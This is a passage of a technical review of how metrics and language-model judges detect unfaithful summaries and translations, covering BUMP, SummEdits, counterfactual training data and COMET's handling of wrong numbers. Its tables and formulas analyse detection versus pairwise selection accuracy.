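| CoCo | 90.8 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| DAE | 87.9 | 63.7 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| BLEU | 66.1 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 76.2 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 71.0 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 59.5 |

BARTScore uses a BART model fine-tuned to write CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. The score is the average log probability that the model assigns to the words of a summary, given the article. QAFactEval and Q² generate questions and check whether the summary and the article lead to the same answers. BLEU counts word sequences that the summary shares with the article. FactCC is the checker trained on artificially altered sentences.

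Of the twelve metrics, BARTScore ranked first in ordering pairs and fifth in ROC AUC, while Q² ranked second to last in ordering and second in ROC AUC. BLEU was no better than chance as a detector, with a ROC AUC of almost exactly 50%, yet it ordered slightly more pairs correctly than Q² did.

All twelve measures ranked pairs less accurately when the error was intrinsic than when it was extrinsic. The gap was widest for BLEU, at 25 points, because a misplaced word from the article may not lower the overlap as a word from outside it does. The gap for BARTScore was one point. BARTScore, DAE and FactCC had slightly higher ROC AUC on the intrinsic errors.

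The ordering column also bears on the 2021 argument that choosing between near-copies needs special training. SummaC, which relies on general entailment models, ordered 68.4% of the pairs correctly, far fewer than DAE, which was trained on flawed paraphrases. This supports the argument, but DAE's lead was smaller on Task 2, where it scored 75.5% and SummaC scored 73.0%, and BARTScore beat both without training on any examples marked as errors.

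### Why the two measures disagree

Both columns use the same scores, so the difference has to come from which texts they compare. Write δ for the average gap between an original's score and that of its edited version, s for the spread of scores between articles, and τ for the spread of the gap from pair to pair. If all of these vary along normal curves,

ROC AUC = Φ(δ / (s√2))

ordering accuracy = Φ(δ / τ)

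The √2 appears because two texts about different articles each add their own spread. BARTScore's ROC AUC of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 0.36s, and the same gap gives 92% correct ordering if τ is about 0.26s. If the two scores in a pair varied independently, τ would be 1.41s, so over four fifths of that spread has cancelled. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97 in Thurstone's formula.

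For QAFactEval, the average gap is about 0.80s and τ is about 0.81s. Its average gap is more than twice as large relative to the spread between articles, which makes it the better detector, but the gap varies much more from pair to pair. For Q², τ is about 1.27s, so hardly anything cancels. One possible reason is that changing a word changes the questions the program generates, so the two versions are in effect scored on different questions. Ties may also have lowered Q²'s ordering accuracy.

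The calculation fits two unknowns to two results, so the match is not evidence that it is right, and Ma and colleagues do not report the spreads. But there is good reason to expect a small τ from how BARTScore works. The probability of each word depends only on the article and the preceding words, so every word before the edit contributes the same amount to both scores. Suppose a summary has 50 words and the edit replaces one with a word 150 times less probable. If the later words keep their probabilities, the average log probability falls by 0.1. The average also varies between articles, with rare names and unusual events, and a spread of 0.28 would make that fall equal to 0.36s.

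Errors in the original summaries also matter less when ranking a pair, because both versions contain them. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, checked 100 reference summaries from the same collection and had to correct about 30% of them. If BUMP's originals are similar, a perfect detector would reject both summaries in about 30% of the pairs, and its ROC AUC could not exceed about 85%. The edited summary would still have one more error than the original, so the correct ranking would not change.

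A newsroom that wants to block unfaithful summaries needs a threshold that works for every article. With BARTScore's gap of 0.36s, even the best threshold would classify only about 57% of these summaries correctly. A selector needs no threshold because it only compares the summaries in a pair. Choosing a selector by ROC AUC would favor Q² over BARTScore, even though Q² fails to pick the original in 34% of these pairs and BARTScore fails in only 8%.

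Ma and colleagues recommend calibration to widen the gap between faithful and unfaithful scores. Stretching the scale would not change either measure, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Subtracting the part of each score that is due to the article would help a detector.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all chatbot answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Recognising which prompts get better answers raises the first figure but doesn't help a judge choose among answers to one prompt. BUMP has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries for each article, so differences between articles can only obscure how well a judge separates the two.

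### Unfaithful, or only unlikely?

BARTScore measures how probable a summary is under a summarisation model and does not compare facts. An ordering accuracy of 91.9% means that the model gave the edited summary a lower probability than the original in 91.9% of the pairs. The article may have made the new word improbable, but the edit may also simply read badly. In one pair, "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" became "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". A model could give the edited version a lower probability without having seen the article. *BARTScore* (2021), which introduced the measure, suggests using the same score for fluency and coherence.

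BARTScore also had an advantage because its BART model had been trained on other summaries from the same collection, so the unedited references closely resembled its training data. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) found that BARTScore agreed better with human judgments of factual consistency when its model had been fine-tuned on the kind of text being scored.

Ma and colleagues show that the edited summaries were mostly less probable than those the BART summariser wrote for the same articles. This adds little to the objection. A summariser writes text to which it assigns high probability, so a correct summary by a person would probably also score lower. The decisive test, which they do not report, would be to score both summaries in each pair without the article. If the original still scored higher about as often, the wording alone would be revealing which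 summary was the original.

Tam and colleagues use a correction that addresses the problem:

score = average over the words of [log P(word | article, earlier words) − log P(word | earlier words)]

An awkward word has a low probability in both terms, so the effect of its awkwardness cancels and only the article's influence remains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) still scores faithful and unfaithful summaries this way.

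Among the measures tested on BUMP, CoCo comes closest. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, designed it to remove the influence of a summariser's habitual wording, such as "green leaves" when the article is about red maple leaves. CoCo takes the probability of each important word given the article and subtracts its probability when the relevant parts of the article are masked. On Task 1, it ordered 90.8% of the pairs correctly, only eight pairs fewer than BARTScore. On Task 2, it ordered 84.7% correctly, compared with 93.4% for BARTScore, a difference of 17 pairs out of 196.

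The eight pairs are not spread evenly across error types. On intrinsic predicate errors, BARTScore was right 96.6% of the time and CoCo 88.8%, the largest gap for any type in Task 1. The St Louis edit is of this type, and forcing a verb from the article into a sentence built for another verb can easily produce bad English. On coreference errors, CoCo did better than BARTScore.

However, CoCo removes only part of the effect, because it subtracts plain probabilities instead of their logarithms. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.6 with the article and 0.3 with the relevant part masked, so it contributes 0.3. An odd word with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 contributes only 0.0009, even though the article made it ten times as likely and the right word only twice as likely. Odd words therefore still score lower. CoCo's results make it unlikely that bad English explains most of BARTScore's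 success on Task 1, but they don't rule out a sizeable contribution, especially on Task 2.

The logarithmic correction has its own weakness, a bias toward text copied from the article. Tam and colleagues used it with BLOOM, a general language model, which gave the correct summary the higher score in 72.4% of pairs based on BBC articles. When the false summary consisted of text copied from a CNN or *Daily Mail* article, BLOOM scored the correct one higher in only 9.6% of pairs. The bias arises because copied text is very probable with the article and much less probable without it. Near-identical summaries share most of their copied words, so the bias should largely cancel between them. It could still matter if the wrong word completes a phrase from the article.

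### Harmful and harmless edits

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) presents SummEdits, a benchmark of 6,348 edited summaries. Unlike BUMP, it includes many edits that change only the wording, which is another way to separate wording from facts. The sources range from news and US bills to Shakespeare scenes and sales calls. An annotator first confirmed that a summary was correct, then GPT-3.5 wrote many small edits of it, and the same annotator judged each one. In a summary about European Commission staff who were "forced" to delete TikTok, changing the word to "instructed" was harmless, while "not required" introduced an error. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 37% of the remaining edits were harmless.

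The models classified one summary at a time as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Balanced accuracy was 90.9% for people, 82.4% for GPT-4, 65.7% for QAFactEval and 58.8% for SummaC. SummaC had scored 96.8% on a small set of errors generated by a program, which swapped names, dates, numbers and pronouns or added negations. GPT-4 did best on inserted negations (92.7%) and worst on antonyms (81.3%) and changed entities (82.2%).

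Many of the false summaries contain several kinds of change. The models' average balanced accuracy was 59.2% for summaries with one kind and 74.1% for those with four, so the errors most like BUMP's were the hardest to detect.

Laban and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the unedited summary alongside the edited one. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9% overall, and from 71.1% to 85.5% on the bills, so much of the difficulty was in finding the detail to check. A selector can also see where its candidates differ, but its task is harder because it isn't told which candidate is correct, whereas the extra summary GPT-4 saw was always correct.

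Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made a harder version of SummEdits, called *SummExecEdit*. Language models replaced a single stretch of text in each summary to produce 2,121 false summaries, which were combined with 2,120 harmless edits from SummEdits. Of more than twenty models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at 73.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 73.3%. Every model accepted the same 60 false summaries.

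The two leading models had very different thresholds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 54% of the false summaries and accepted about 94% of the correct ones, a figure inferred from its overall accuracy. GPT-4o caught 73% and accepted 74%. Assuming normal score distributions, these figures would correspond to a ROC AUC of about 87% for Claude and 81% for GPT-4o, a clear difference that is not visible in their accuracies.

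SummExecEdit provides limited evidence about near-copies. The researchers removed edits that changed a date or number or swapped in an antonym, because they considered them too trivial, so it has no cases like "Monday" changed to "Tuesday". They also checked only a pilot sample by hand. In that sample, about 7% of the suitably small edits by the two models they later used introduced no error, so some of the "missed" errors in the full set may not be errors.

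These models are also about two years old. More recent work has used SummEdits for other purposes, such as correcting errors (Xie and Ni took their 100 news summaries from it) or, in *PrefixNLI* (2025), finding where a summary goes wrong. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from chatbot answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was asked to improve answers containing planted errors, with no hint about what was wrong. It fixed 75.0% of the swapped entities and between 83% and 85% of the other kinds of error, which included omissions and reversed causes.

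### When a direct comparison helps

Side-by-side judging helped GPT-5 in Landesberg's experiment, but other tests have given mixed results. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 matched pairs of chatbot answers, and one answer in each pair misused what the chatbot knew about the user. When language models scored the answers separately, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. When the models compared the answers side by side, they chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs. Comparison resolved most of the ties but also produced more wrong choices than separate scoring.

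Some ties occur even though the model detected the error. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports that language models sometimes mentioned a planted error in their explanation but did not lower the score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found the same fault in models that judge answers about images, though less often when the models compared two answers.

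Some models are worse at spotting an error when they compare two texts than when they judge one. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers from a science forum, planting one error in each, for instance by changing "DNA" to "RNA". GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged answers singly and 60% when it had to pick which of two contained the error. Llama 3.3 fell from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing, while one of the Gemma models improved from 65% to 71%. The models had no source text to consult, and although a pair shows where the answers differ, a model can't tell whether "DNA" or "RNA" is right without the relevant biology.

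A model could have judged each answer separately and compared the results, so missing knowledge can't explain why accuracy fell. Some of the drop may come from the comparison format. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges of mathematical proofs, counts a comparison as correct only if the model picks the same proof whichever is shown first. One model, Gödel-Prover-SFT, scored 36.4% when it judged proofs one at a time and 0.8% when it compared them, because its choice depended heavily on the order.

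## Training on edited examples: what carries over and what does not

On BUMP's Task 1, FactCC ordered fewer pairs correctly than BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences. This is some evidence against the idea that a selector needs training on small differences, because FactCC was trained on about a million sentences, half of which a program had falsified with a small edit.

### A million edits from a program

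Large collections of labelled summary errors did not exist when Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, so they wrote rules to imitate the errors they had seen most often: wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Their program picks a random sentence from a CNN or *Daily Mail* article and labels it consistent, since the article contains it. It also translates the sentence into another language and back, which gives a paraphrase with the same label. From these it makes inconsistent versions with four kinds of edit:

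- replacing a name with another name from the article
- replacing a number or date with another from the article
- exchanging one pronoun for another
- adding or removing "not"

The program also duplicates or drops random words so that the model learns to handle clumsy writing. BERT then learns to predict each sentence's label from the sentence and its whole article.

On 503 sentences written by ten real summarisers, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, while BERT trained on MNLI got 51.5%, little better than guessing. The comparison put the MNLI model at a disadvantage because it was given whole articles, which Laban and colleagues later found to be a large handicap. Kryściński's group had also removed the neutral examples from its training data, leaving no claims that the premise neither supports nor contradicts.

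FactCC's advantage nearly disappears on the 373 ranking pairs, which remove the problem of length. It scored 70.0%, better than Falke's MNLI-trained BERT but slightly worse than two later BERT runs.

The program records which words it changed, so the researchers could also train a version that highlights suspect words. This version was slightly less accurate (72.9%), but people checked summaries 21% faster with its highlights.

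### Traces of the rule

A model can do well on edited examples without learning to check facts. The rule for swapping names puts people, places and institutions in one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which is clearly wrong even without the article. Even a sensible swap often leaves a sentence that matches an article sentence in all but one name, and a model could learn to look for that pattern. Real summarisers also make many mistakes that are not swaps. When Kryściński's group examined FactCC's errors, most involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to produce by rule.

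Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested how far this kind of training carries over. They trained their dependency-arc model, DAE, on FactCC-style edits, on the tenth-best outputs of a paraphrasing program, and on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The table gives balanced accuracy on real summaries.

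| Training errors | CNN/*Daily Mail* | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made by rule | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 53.0% |
| Real XSum errors, marked by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

(The 55.9% belongs to the best of three models trained on the XSum annotations.)

The models were consistently more than 90% accurate on new artificial errors of the kind they had trained on. That accuracy stayed level during training while accuracy on real errors fluctuated, so the researchers could not use it to decide when to stop training.

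Summarisers make different errors on the two news collections. About 60% of BART's errors on XSum were extrinsic, whereas summarisers trained on CNN and the *Daily Mail* mostly garbled events while shortening or merging sentences. One put two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there. Rules for swapping names imitate neither pattern well. The human annotations were also limited, helping on XSum but proving almost useless on the other collection. Their XSum results also benefited from training and test summaries that came from the same systems.

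The 2021 selector largely avoided this problem because the same swapping procedure produced both its training pairs and its candidates. Its results therefore provide little evidence about selecting among candidates that a language model has written freely.

### People as editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers edit film reviews to stop classifiers from relying on accidental patterns, such as treating "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. In one review, a "thoroughly captivating" thriller became "thoroughly mind numbing". Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and ended up with 1,707 training reviews, each paired with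 its revision.

BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them revised, was compared with BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews. Including revised reviews lowered accuracy on original test reviews from 90.2% to 88.5% but raised accuracy on revised test reviews from 86.1% to 95.1%. Some of that rise may come from recognising the editors' style, because another BERT model could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But accuracy also rose on unedited texts from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Those gains are good evidence that edited examples can teach something general about sentiment.

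For inference, workers took pairs from SNLI and rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each original pair now had four edited versions, 8,300 training pairs in all. BERT's accuracy was as follows:

| Training set | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
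|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The revised hypotheses are closest to a selection task, because the premise stays fixed while the statement about it changes slightly. On these, the edited data added only 3.5 points, while sixty times as much ordinary data added 8.2. The 20-point gain on revised premises probably came from unlearning a shortcut rather than from finer boundaries. In ordinary SNLI, a model can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone, but this fails when the same hypothesis appears with several premises and different labels. A selector gains less from unlearning this shortcut because its candidates already share one source.

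### Why edits ought to help

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, provide a theoretical case for local edits. They start from the assumption that, in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the label. "Amazing" can occur in a scathing review, so its presence alone should leave the odds at 50:50. Real datasets depart from this because the people who make them have habits. Suppose that whenever a collector meets word i with a negative label, there is a chance rᵢ that they reject the example and draw another. Then

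share of positive labels among examples with word i = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

If rᵢ is 0.5, the share is 67%. More data from the same collectors will not bring it back to 50%.

Editing examples can remove a misleading correlation between a word and the verdict. Suppose 67% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, and editors reverse every verdict but leave that word in place. Then 67% of the edited reviews containing it are positive, and in the combined set the word no longer predicts the verdict.

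The paper's theorem, which covers only the edited examples, shows that a word carries no information about the label in exactly three cases: the original collection was unbiased towards it, every edit adds or removes it, or the label changes in half of the edited examples that contain it. Only the last is practical, so the researchers advise editors to change the label about half the time. They checked this on two of the 2020 contrast sets. In one, edits to yes-or-no questions about a paragraph changed the label a little under half the time, and most word biases disappeared from the edited questions. In the other, edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

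The proof assumes that which words occur, which words get edited and whether the label changes are all independent. Human editors violate this assumption because they choose words that affect the label, as when someone changes "captivating" to "mind numbing". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as guidance rather than a guarantee.

Another of their arguments concerns local decision boundaries more directly. When inputs have many features, a random sample will almost never contain two that differ in just one. The data then don't show how often a single change should flip the label, and a learner biased toward simple functions may settle on one that changes too rarely. Adding edited neighbours rules that function out because it no longer fits the training data. But this works only near the edited examples, and elsewhere the model can be as insensitive as before.

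### The dispute over generalisation

Soon after Kaushik's experiment, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether models trained on its inference data did better on MNLI. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited data gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than the ordinary samples. Adding the edits therefore helped no more than adding the same number of new examples would have.

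Huang's group suspected that the edited examples lacked variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary samples, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, as other work had suggested, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data.

This does not contradict the sentiment results, which concerned another task. It also does not show whether the edits improved the model's handling of near-copies, because MNLI contains few of them. A model could get better at telling near-copies apart without scoring higher on MNLI.

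Joshi and He (2021) ran the more relevant test in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They sorted the SNLI edits by kind, trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time, and tested it on the others. Each training set had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions, while the control set had 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training set | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
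|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

In these three tests, training on one kind of edit made the model better at that kind and worse than the control at the other two. After training on insertions, the model scored 14 points below the control on negations but above it on deletions. Training on whole-phrase replacements worked better, probably because this category is so broad. The resulting model beat the control on replaced, inserted and deleted words but scored below it on negations and numbers.

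The cancellation that makes "horror" harmless can also teach a model to ignore words that matter. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". "Two" appears in both sentences, once with a true label and once with a false one, so the model learns that the number doesn't matter. It may then wrongly accept "the three children are eating" for the same picture. A model trained on these pairs can't distinguish an irrelevant word from one that matters but that no editor changed.

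Joshi and He proved this for a simple linear model in which some features reliably indicate the label and others do so only by accident. If the edits change only some of the reliable features, training on them can produce a larger error than training on no edits at all. With equal signal strength in the reliable and accidental features, they put the threshold at about 77%: the edits do harm if the features they change carry less than that share of the reliable signal, measured by its square. (Solving the equations with the assumptions as stated gives 50% instead, which makes harm less likely but leaves the argument intact.)

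Editors do pick words that matter. Adding noise to the words they changed hurts a classifier more than adding noise elsewhere, according to *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020). But they don't pick all the words that matter. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose.

The crowdworkers also used negation to create contradictions more often than SNLI's writers had. On MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions, training on edited data instead of ordinary data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang's group saw a similar drop when they appended the empty phrase "and false is not true" to hypotheses. This matters for a selector when only one of its candidates contains "not".

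Stronger models seem to gain less from edited data. Training on it raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, a change within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model already learns the useful features from ordinary examples, so narrow edits would add little.

### Rules, people or language models

Programs, people and language models can all write the wrong versions, but each sometimes writes a correct one by mistake. For example, a program might replace "UN" with "United Nations" in a true sentence and label the result false. Training on that pair teaches a selector to score two candidates differently when they should score the same. Human checks catch many such errors, as with the 9% of SNLI data that Kaushik's group discarded, but they add to the cost.

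*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) trained models to match images with automatically edited captions, and removing the examples that people had judged mislabelled made little difference to the results. This is some evidence that the remaining labelling mistakes do little harm in large training sets. It may not hold for selectors, because finding the right image for a caption requires less precision than ranking two sentences that differ in a date.

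Varied edits may matter more than perfect labels. When two of Kaushik's workers revised the same review, the positions they edited overlapped by only about 25%, so one revision shows only some of the ways to reverse a review's sentiment. The researchers kept one revision per review, which lost some of that variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to make looser, larger changes to reviews. In some settings, training on these worked better than training on the human edits. Larger changes suit a sentiment classifier, but they give a selector less practice at telling near-identical outputs apart.

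Another option is to copy the errors that a particular system makes. Liu, Sun and Gao (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization on Customer Feedback*, found that about 70% of their summarisers' unfaithful summaries either named the wrong item or misdescribed a defect. They wrote rules to introduce those two errors into summaries and trained the summariser itself to avoid the corrupted versions. With BART, this corrected 63.6% of the wrong items and 50.0% of the wrong descriptions, and only 1.2% of the summaries went from faithful to unfaithful. The sample was small (124 summaries), and the rules were written for errors in summaries of online shoppers' complaints, so the result shows how well this training can work when the edits closely match the system's errors, but not whether the improvement transfers.

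Language models can write more plausible errors than rules can. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), three language models filled gaps in computer code with four types of wrong completion, such as a call to the wrong method or an undefined variable. Training at full scale needed all four types, which agrees with Joshi and He's finding about variety. The paper also measures how often each wrong completion fools a panel of language-model judges. Training on only the examples that fooled the panel most took far less data, with no loss of quality.

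*PrefixNLI* chose which errors to generate by looking at what an early version of its detector missed. That version had trouble with slightly altered details and with claims that the source suggests but does not support, so *PrefixNLI* added more generated examples of both kinds. This fills gaps, but only those that show up in the development data.

### A 2026 fact-checker on unfamiliar errors

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better tests of whether training on model-written errors carries over. For each source document, language models wrote a supported text and then nine false versions, each with a different kind of error, such as stating a forecast as fact or reversing cause and effect. People checked 100 training examples and found 95% of the errors valid. The researchers fine-tuned two open models of about eight billion parameters on 15,660 examples. The models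 learned to name the type of error, quote the evidence, explain the problem and correct it.

On new examples from the same process, the version based on Qwen3 identified the error type with a balanced accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o, the best general model without this training. Its balanced accuracy fell to 81.5% when DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from another company, wrote the errors. Bai and colleagues interpret the remaining lead as a sign that their models had learned the logic of the errors rather than one generator's style. But DeepSeek had followed the same nine recipes, so the test changed only which model wrote the errors.

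FRANK is a stricter test because humans annotated its errors and its texts come from a different collection. The Qwen version's balanced accuracy at recognising whether there was any error at all was 93.5% on the home benchmark and 77.2% on FRANK. GPT-5 scored 76.5% on FRANK without special training, so the Qwen version's large lead on the home benchmark shrank to 0.7 percentage points.

The training still improved the smaller model considerably. Before training, Qwen3 scored 65.3% on FRANK, or 70.2% when shown one worked example. On six other fact-checking benchmarks, its average F1 score rose from 72.5% to 83.7%, above the dedicated checker MiniCheck (81.4%) and slightly below GPT-5 (85.9%). The Llama version's average rose from 62.4% to 77.5%, still below MiniCheck's.

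Near-identical examples don't explain all of the improvement. On the home benchmark, the Llama version fell from 90.9% to 75.0% without the explanations and corrections. A Qwen model trained on the same texts with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error", also did worse on FRANK and on the six other benchmarks. Its training data included all the small edits, but not what each edit had changed or why the result was false.

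## Choosing among translations: wrong numbers and names that a good metric let through

Samples from a translation system usually differ in many ways. One may have the right year but a clumsy opening, while another reads well but gets the year wrong. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) selected from pools like this using COMET, a learned translation metric that agreed well with human ratings. The translations it selected had more wrong numbers than those selected by much cruder metrics.

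### Picking the most typical translation

COMET scores a translation using the source, the translation and a reference translation, which is normally written by a person. A pretrained multilingual model turns each text into an embedding, and a further layer, trained on human ratings of translations, turns the three embeddings into one score. Amrhein and Sennrich used a 2020 version trained on overall ratings and a 2021 version trained on scores based on errors that professional translators had marked.

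At the moment of choosing, a selector has no human reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the samples as references for one another. Write C for the set of samples and u(x, h, h′) for the score of candidate h when x is the source and h′ takes the place of the reference. The method picks the h that maximises

(1/|C|) Σ u(x, h, h′), with the sum taken over all h′ in C

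The method picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. If the samples reflect how likely each translation is to be right, this candidate also has the lowest expected loss, which gives the method its name. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size, so 100 samples require about 10,000. *When is more search useful?* (2026) contrasts this with reranking, which scores each candidate only once, against the source.

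The method should work well for numbers. If most samples have 1970, a sample with 1980 differs from most of the pool on that point.

### When 1970 became 1980

Amrhein and Sennrich trained their own systems to translate between German and English and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction. They then selected translations with COMET, BLEU and chrF++, which counts the short sequences of characters and words that two texts share.

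In one German sentence, someone called Green leaves a band in 1970, three years after its founding. With chrF++, the method picked "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970". With COMET, it picked "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". Avoiding the un-English "Already" may have outweighed the wrong decade in COMET's score, though we can't tell from a single example. The researchers found several such cases in which most of the samples had the right number.

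A program compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source across the whole test set. The match score in the table combines the share of the source's numbers that the translation kept and the share of the translation's numbers that occur in the source. Some mismatches are legitimate, such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00", so the researchers checked the mismatches by hand and counted the actual errors.

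| Method | Genuine number errors | Match, German to English | Match, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| Beam search | – | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Human translation | – | 93.2 | 93.5 |

Beam search builds one translation word by word, keeping only the most probable partial versions. It matched the source's numbers better than any of the selection methods. Random samples contain wrong numbers that beam search would rarely produce, so part of the problem comes from the pool of candidates. But all four metrics chose from the same pools, so the gap between BLEU and COMET comes from the selection.

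Personal names followed the same pattern in translations into German. Their score for matching a human translation was 70.0 with beam search, about 62 when BLEU or chrF++ was used to choose the translation, and 54.2 and 53.3 with the two versions of COMET. In translations into English, the 2020 version of COMET did as well as BLEU.

The 16.6% overstates COMET's weakness in ordinary use, where the reference is a proper translation. When the researchers chose the sample closest to two human translations instead of to the other samples, the 2021 version's match score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in German. This was slightly better than BLEU in English (90.8), but BLEU still scored much higher in German (92.1).

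### The cost of a wrong digit

Amrhein and Sennrich next measured how much COMET's score depends on a single detail. They changed one number in a human translation and compared the edited translation with the same 100 samples as before. Some edits added, removed or replaced one digit, and others replaced the whole number. They made corresponding edits to names and ordinary nouns. The table gives the average change in the 2020 version's score.

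| Compared with | Changed number | Changed name | Changed noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| Two human translations | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.360 |

For the second row, the researchers edited beam-search translations, which is closer to COMET's intended use. The score fell further, but changing a noun still lowered it about five times as much as changing a number. BLEU fell more for changed numbers and names than for changed nouns. One reason is that nouns often have synonyms. If the other samples already use a different word, changing the noun doesn't lower BLEU. Most samples contain the same number, so changing it does.

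The comparison with nouns is not entirely fair, because an extra letter makes a noun a misspelling and a random replacement noun often produces nonsense, while a number with an extra digit is still a number. A second human translation of the same sentence is a better comparison. Replacing one human translation with the other moved COMET's score up or down by 0.111 on average, three times the drop caused by a wrong number.

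Thurstone's formula can be used with these figures to estimate roughly how often COMET would choose the correct translation. If the score differences between correct translations follow a normal curve centred on zero, an average absolute difference of 0.111 implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. COMET would then score a correct translation above a differently worded one containing an error only about 60% of the time if the error were a wrong number, and about 95% of the time if it were a wrong noun.

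### Noticing an error and giving it enough weight

An earlier test seems to contradict these results. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a shared task that compares metrics. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, took Chinese texts with two human translations each. They changed a number in one translation, for instance from 65 people to 400, and used the other as the reference. They then checked whether each metric scored the unchanged version higher, and reported

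τ = (correctly ordered pairs − wrongly ordered pairs) / (all ordered pairs)

The 2021 version of COMET had a τ of 0.993, so it ranked about 99.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 95% for chrF and 86% for BLEU. The metric that let through the most wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment was therefore better than chrF and BLEU at detecting them in these pairs.

Amrhein and Sennrich reply that a real pool seldom contains a perfect translation together with variants that differ from it in one respect. A metric therefore has to rank many kinds of error by severity. This reconciles the two results. Between near-copies, all other score differences cancel, so even a tiny penalty puts the right version first. COMET penalized nearly every wrong number, but the penalty of 0.037 was too small for freely written samples, where harmless rewording produces score differences of 0.111.

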